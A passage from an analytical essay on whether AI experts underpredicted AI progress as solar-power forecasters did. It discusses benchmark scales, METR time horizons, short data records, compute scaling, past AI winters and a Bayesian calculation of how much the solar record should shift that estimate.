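Even if all four premises are partly true, AI differs from solar power in ways that may matter. One is that solar power is measured in gigawatts, a physical unit, and dollars, a unit of account, while AI benchmarks stand in for an ability that nobody has defined. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* explains the difficulty. To say that progress is exponential, we need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of ability. A maths test doesn't provide one, since someone who scores six out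 of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores four.

The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Leading models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a fairly straight line, while their METR time horizons have curved sharply upwards. According to the essay, the two measures show essentially the same trend, because a model's time horizon doubles with each six-point rise in the percentage of METR's tasks it completes. A steady rise in that percentage therefore looks like exponential growth when measured in hours.

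If time horizons measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI, which would be odd. The essay argues that this happens because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, the exponential in METR's chart is partly due to how much longer people take on harder tasks.

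This weakens the argument as it applies to human-level AI, because we can't say that experts failed to recognise exponential growth in ability without knowing whether ability grows exponentially. The problem doesn't affect predictions about METR's chart, because anyone can check those predictions against later measurements.

It also doesn't affect forecasts of quantities with ordinary units, such as revenue. The forecasters surveyed for 2025 underestimated leading AI companies' revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But many had also assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, and Epoch AI's figures imply that even threefold growth from the correct starting figure would have given a forecast too low by a factor of 1.6. This is the closest AI equivalent to the missed solar forecasts, although these forecasters expected rapid growth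 to continue and it sped up, whereas the IEA assumed that growth would stop.

### A shorter record

By 2013 there were 33 years of price data for solar modules. OpenAI's estimate of the growth in computing power covered about five years, and the results for large language models covered less. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the typical error of an unbiased forecast ten years ahead is 3.7 times the typical yearly shock if the forecast is based on 33 past yearly changes, and 7.7 times if it is based on five.

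The shorter record weakens the argument because it gave AI experts a better reason to be cautious about extending the trend. It also makes any large miss weaker evidence of bias, since chance alone produces larger misses when the record is short. The formula may even be too favorable to AI, because it assumes that the trend has no ceiling and that the forecaster measures the right quantity.

This difference shrinks every year. Someone who dismissed METR's trend in late 2026 would be dismissing more than seven years of measurements, and couldn't cite a lack of data as easily as someone writing in 2019.

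### Exponential spending and steady gains

AI may improve roughly in a straight line while the resources that go into it grow exponentially. *The Scaling Paradox* discusses OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, o1's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as much computing power as the one before.

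In the simplest version of this, ability A depends on computing power C as

A = a + b × log₁₀ C

where a and b are constants. If computing power grows tenfold a year from a starting value C₀, then after t years

A = a + b × log₁₀ C₀ + b × t.

Ability then rises by the same amount b every year. In the scatterplot experiments, people extended straight lines quite accurately, so exponential growth bias shouldn't distort a forecast of A. It could still distort a forecast of C if someone found it hard to believe how much companies would soon spend.

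This changes the argument more than it weakens it. The mistake to look for is now an assumption that spending on computing power would soon level off, rather than a failure to see that AI's abilities were growing exponentially. That assumption would closely resemble the IEA's forecasts of flat solar additions. But a forecaster would have had better reasons for it than the IEA did, because spending that starts at a few million dollars and keeps growing tenfold would run up against the size of the world economy within years.

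The formula also implies that progress can continue even if spending slows. If computing power doubled each year instead of growing tenfold, ability would still rise by 0.3 × b a year, about 30% of the earlier pace. People who expected scaling to "hit a wall" may therefore have been right about the financial limit but overestimated its effect. However, the formula is a simplification, and equal gains on a mathematics test may not correspond to equal gains on other measures.

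### Agency scenarios and personal forecasts

The IEA's long-range projections show what follows from stated policies, while researchers in AI surveys say what they personally expect. The researchers therefore can't blame a miss on an assumption that someone else chose. If AI experts were too slow, their own judgement failed, and in this respect the argument that experts underpredict is stronger for AI than for solar power.

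This difference removes an excuse, but it also weakens the inference from solar to AI. Koomey suggests that the flat solar projections came from treating growth as the product of policy, which meant that growth would stop unless policies kept getting stronger. AI researchers answering a survey had no reason to think that way and no energy model with built-in limits. The IEA could also repeat one assumption year after year because it was one institution using much the same methods, whereas each AI survey reached mostly new people. A solar record that reflects the habits of one agency, and of modellers who calibrated their work to it, is weak evidence about hundreds of researchers answering separately.

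### A history of failed optimism

AI's early disappointments gave the researchers who lived through them reason to distrust exciting trends, and solar forecasters had no equivalent experience. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Funding and interest collapsed in two periods known as AI winters, roughly from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000.

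Trusting exponential trends also has a poor record among futurists. *Futurist predictions* grades the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions as 7% accurate and lists his faith in continued exponential progress among his methods. Erdil recalls that in 1999 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations a second and combined this with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. That date is now close to what many people who follow AI expect. Still, an expert in 2016 who knew only Kurzweil's general record would have been right to give the 2029 prediction little weight.

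We can estimate how far history alone would justify long timelines. Researchers founded the field in 1956, so by 2016 they had been trying to build human-level AI for 60 years. From that, Lindy's law gives a 10% chance of success within about seven more years and a 50% chance within 60. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Their answers are close to what someone who knew only how long the field had been trying would say.

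The match may be a coincidence, and Lindy's law is as doubtful here as it is for predicting when trends will end. But the match shows why the history is hard to classify. The history was fair evidence that makes long timelines in 2016 look reasonable, which weakens the argument. It was also an anchor if researchers relied on it so heavily that they ignored the progress since 2012. To tell whether they weighed it fairly or anchored on it, we would need to know why earlier predictions had failed. Someone who thought the early researchers simply lacked computing power should have become more optimistic as computing power grew, while someone who thought they lacked the right ideas had less reason to. The winters don't settle why the predictions failed, because chess programs kept improving through both.

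### How much should the solar record change the estimate?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the parts of the argument fit together. Let G be the claim that experts in general tend to underpredict exponential trends, and let U be the claim that AI experts underreacted before 2020. Suppose that G has a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that U is 70% likely if G is true and 50% likely if it is false. Then

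P(U) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60.

Now suppose that the record in solar power and other fields is three times likelier if G is true than if it is false. The odds on G rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 0.75, and

P(U) = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65.

If evidence makes a general tendency much more likely, the probability that AI experts underreacted rises by only five percentage points. Even proof of the tendency would raise that probability to no more than 70%. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with G starting at 0.5 in each case.

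| How much likelier the record is if G is true | P(U) if G is true | P(U) if G is false | P(U) before | P(U) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 70% | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 3 times | 70% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 20 times | 70% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 3 times | 90% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| 20 times | 90% | 30% | 60% | 87% |

The solar record matters a great deal only if a general tendency to underreact would almost certainly have affected AI experts, and if they would probably have reacted properly without it. That would require the solar misses to have had a cause that applies about as strongly in AI. The known causes give little reason to think so, because many were specific to energy models and the most general one, exponential growth bias, matters least for questions about dates.

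Selective citation reduces the effect further. If many fields have growing trends and people cite the forecasts that failed most dramatically, they will find something like the solar record whether or not experts are biased in general. The factor of three then falls towards one, as in the top row of the table. Counting the overoptimistic forecasts for sequencing, nuclear power and air capture would also lower the factor.

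Evidence about AI forecasts bears more directly on whether AI experts underreacted than evidence from other fields does. If an observation about AI experts is three times as likely when they underreacted as when they didn't, it raises the probability that they did from 60% to 82%. Equally strong evidence about experts in general raises it only to 65%. The whole record from other fields, if it is that strong, therefore raises the probability as much as a single observation about AI experts that is 1.24 times as likely when they underreacted.

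A modest piece of contrary evidence can therefore cancel it. If the balanced errors in the 2016 milestones are half as likely if AI experts underreacted as if they did not, the probability would fall from 65% to 48%. If the unchanged survey date of 2022 is twice as likely under underreaction, the probability would return to 65%. Reasonable people could choose other numbers for both observations, and those choices would change the answer far more than another decade of missed solar projections.
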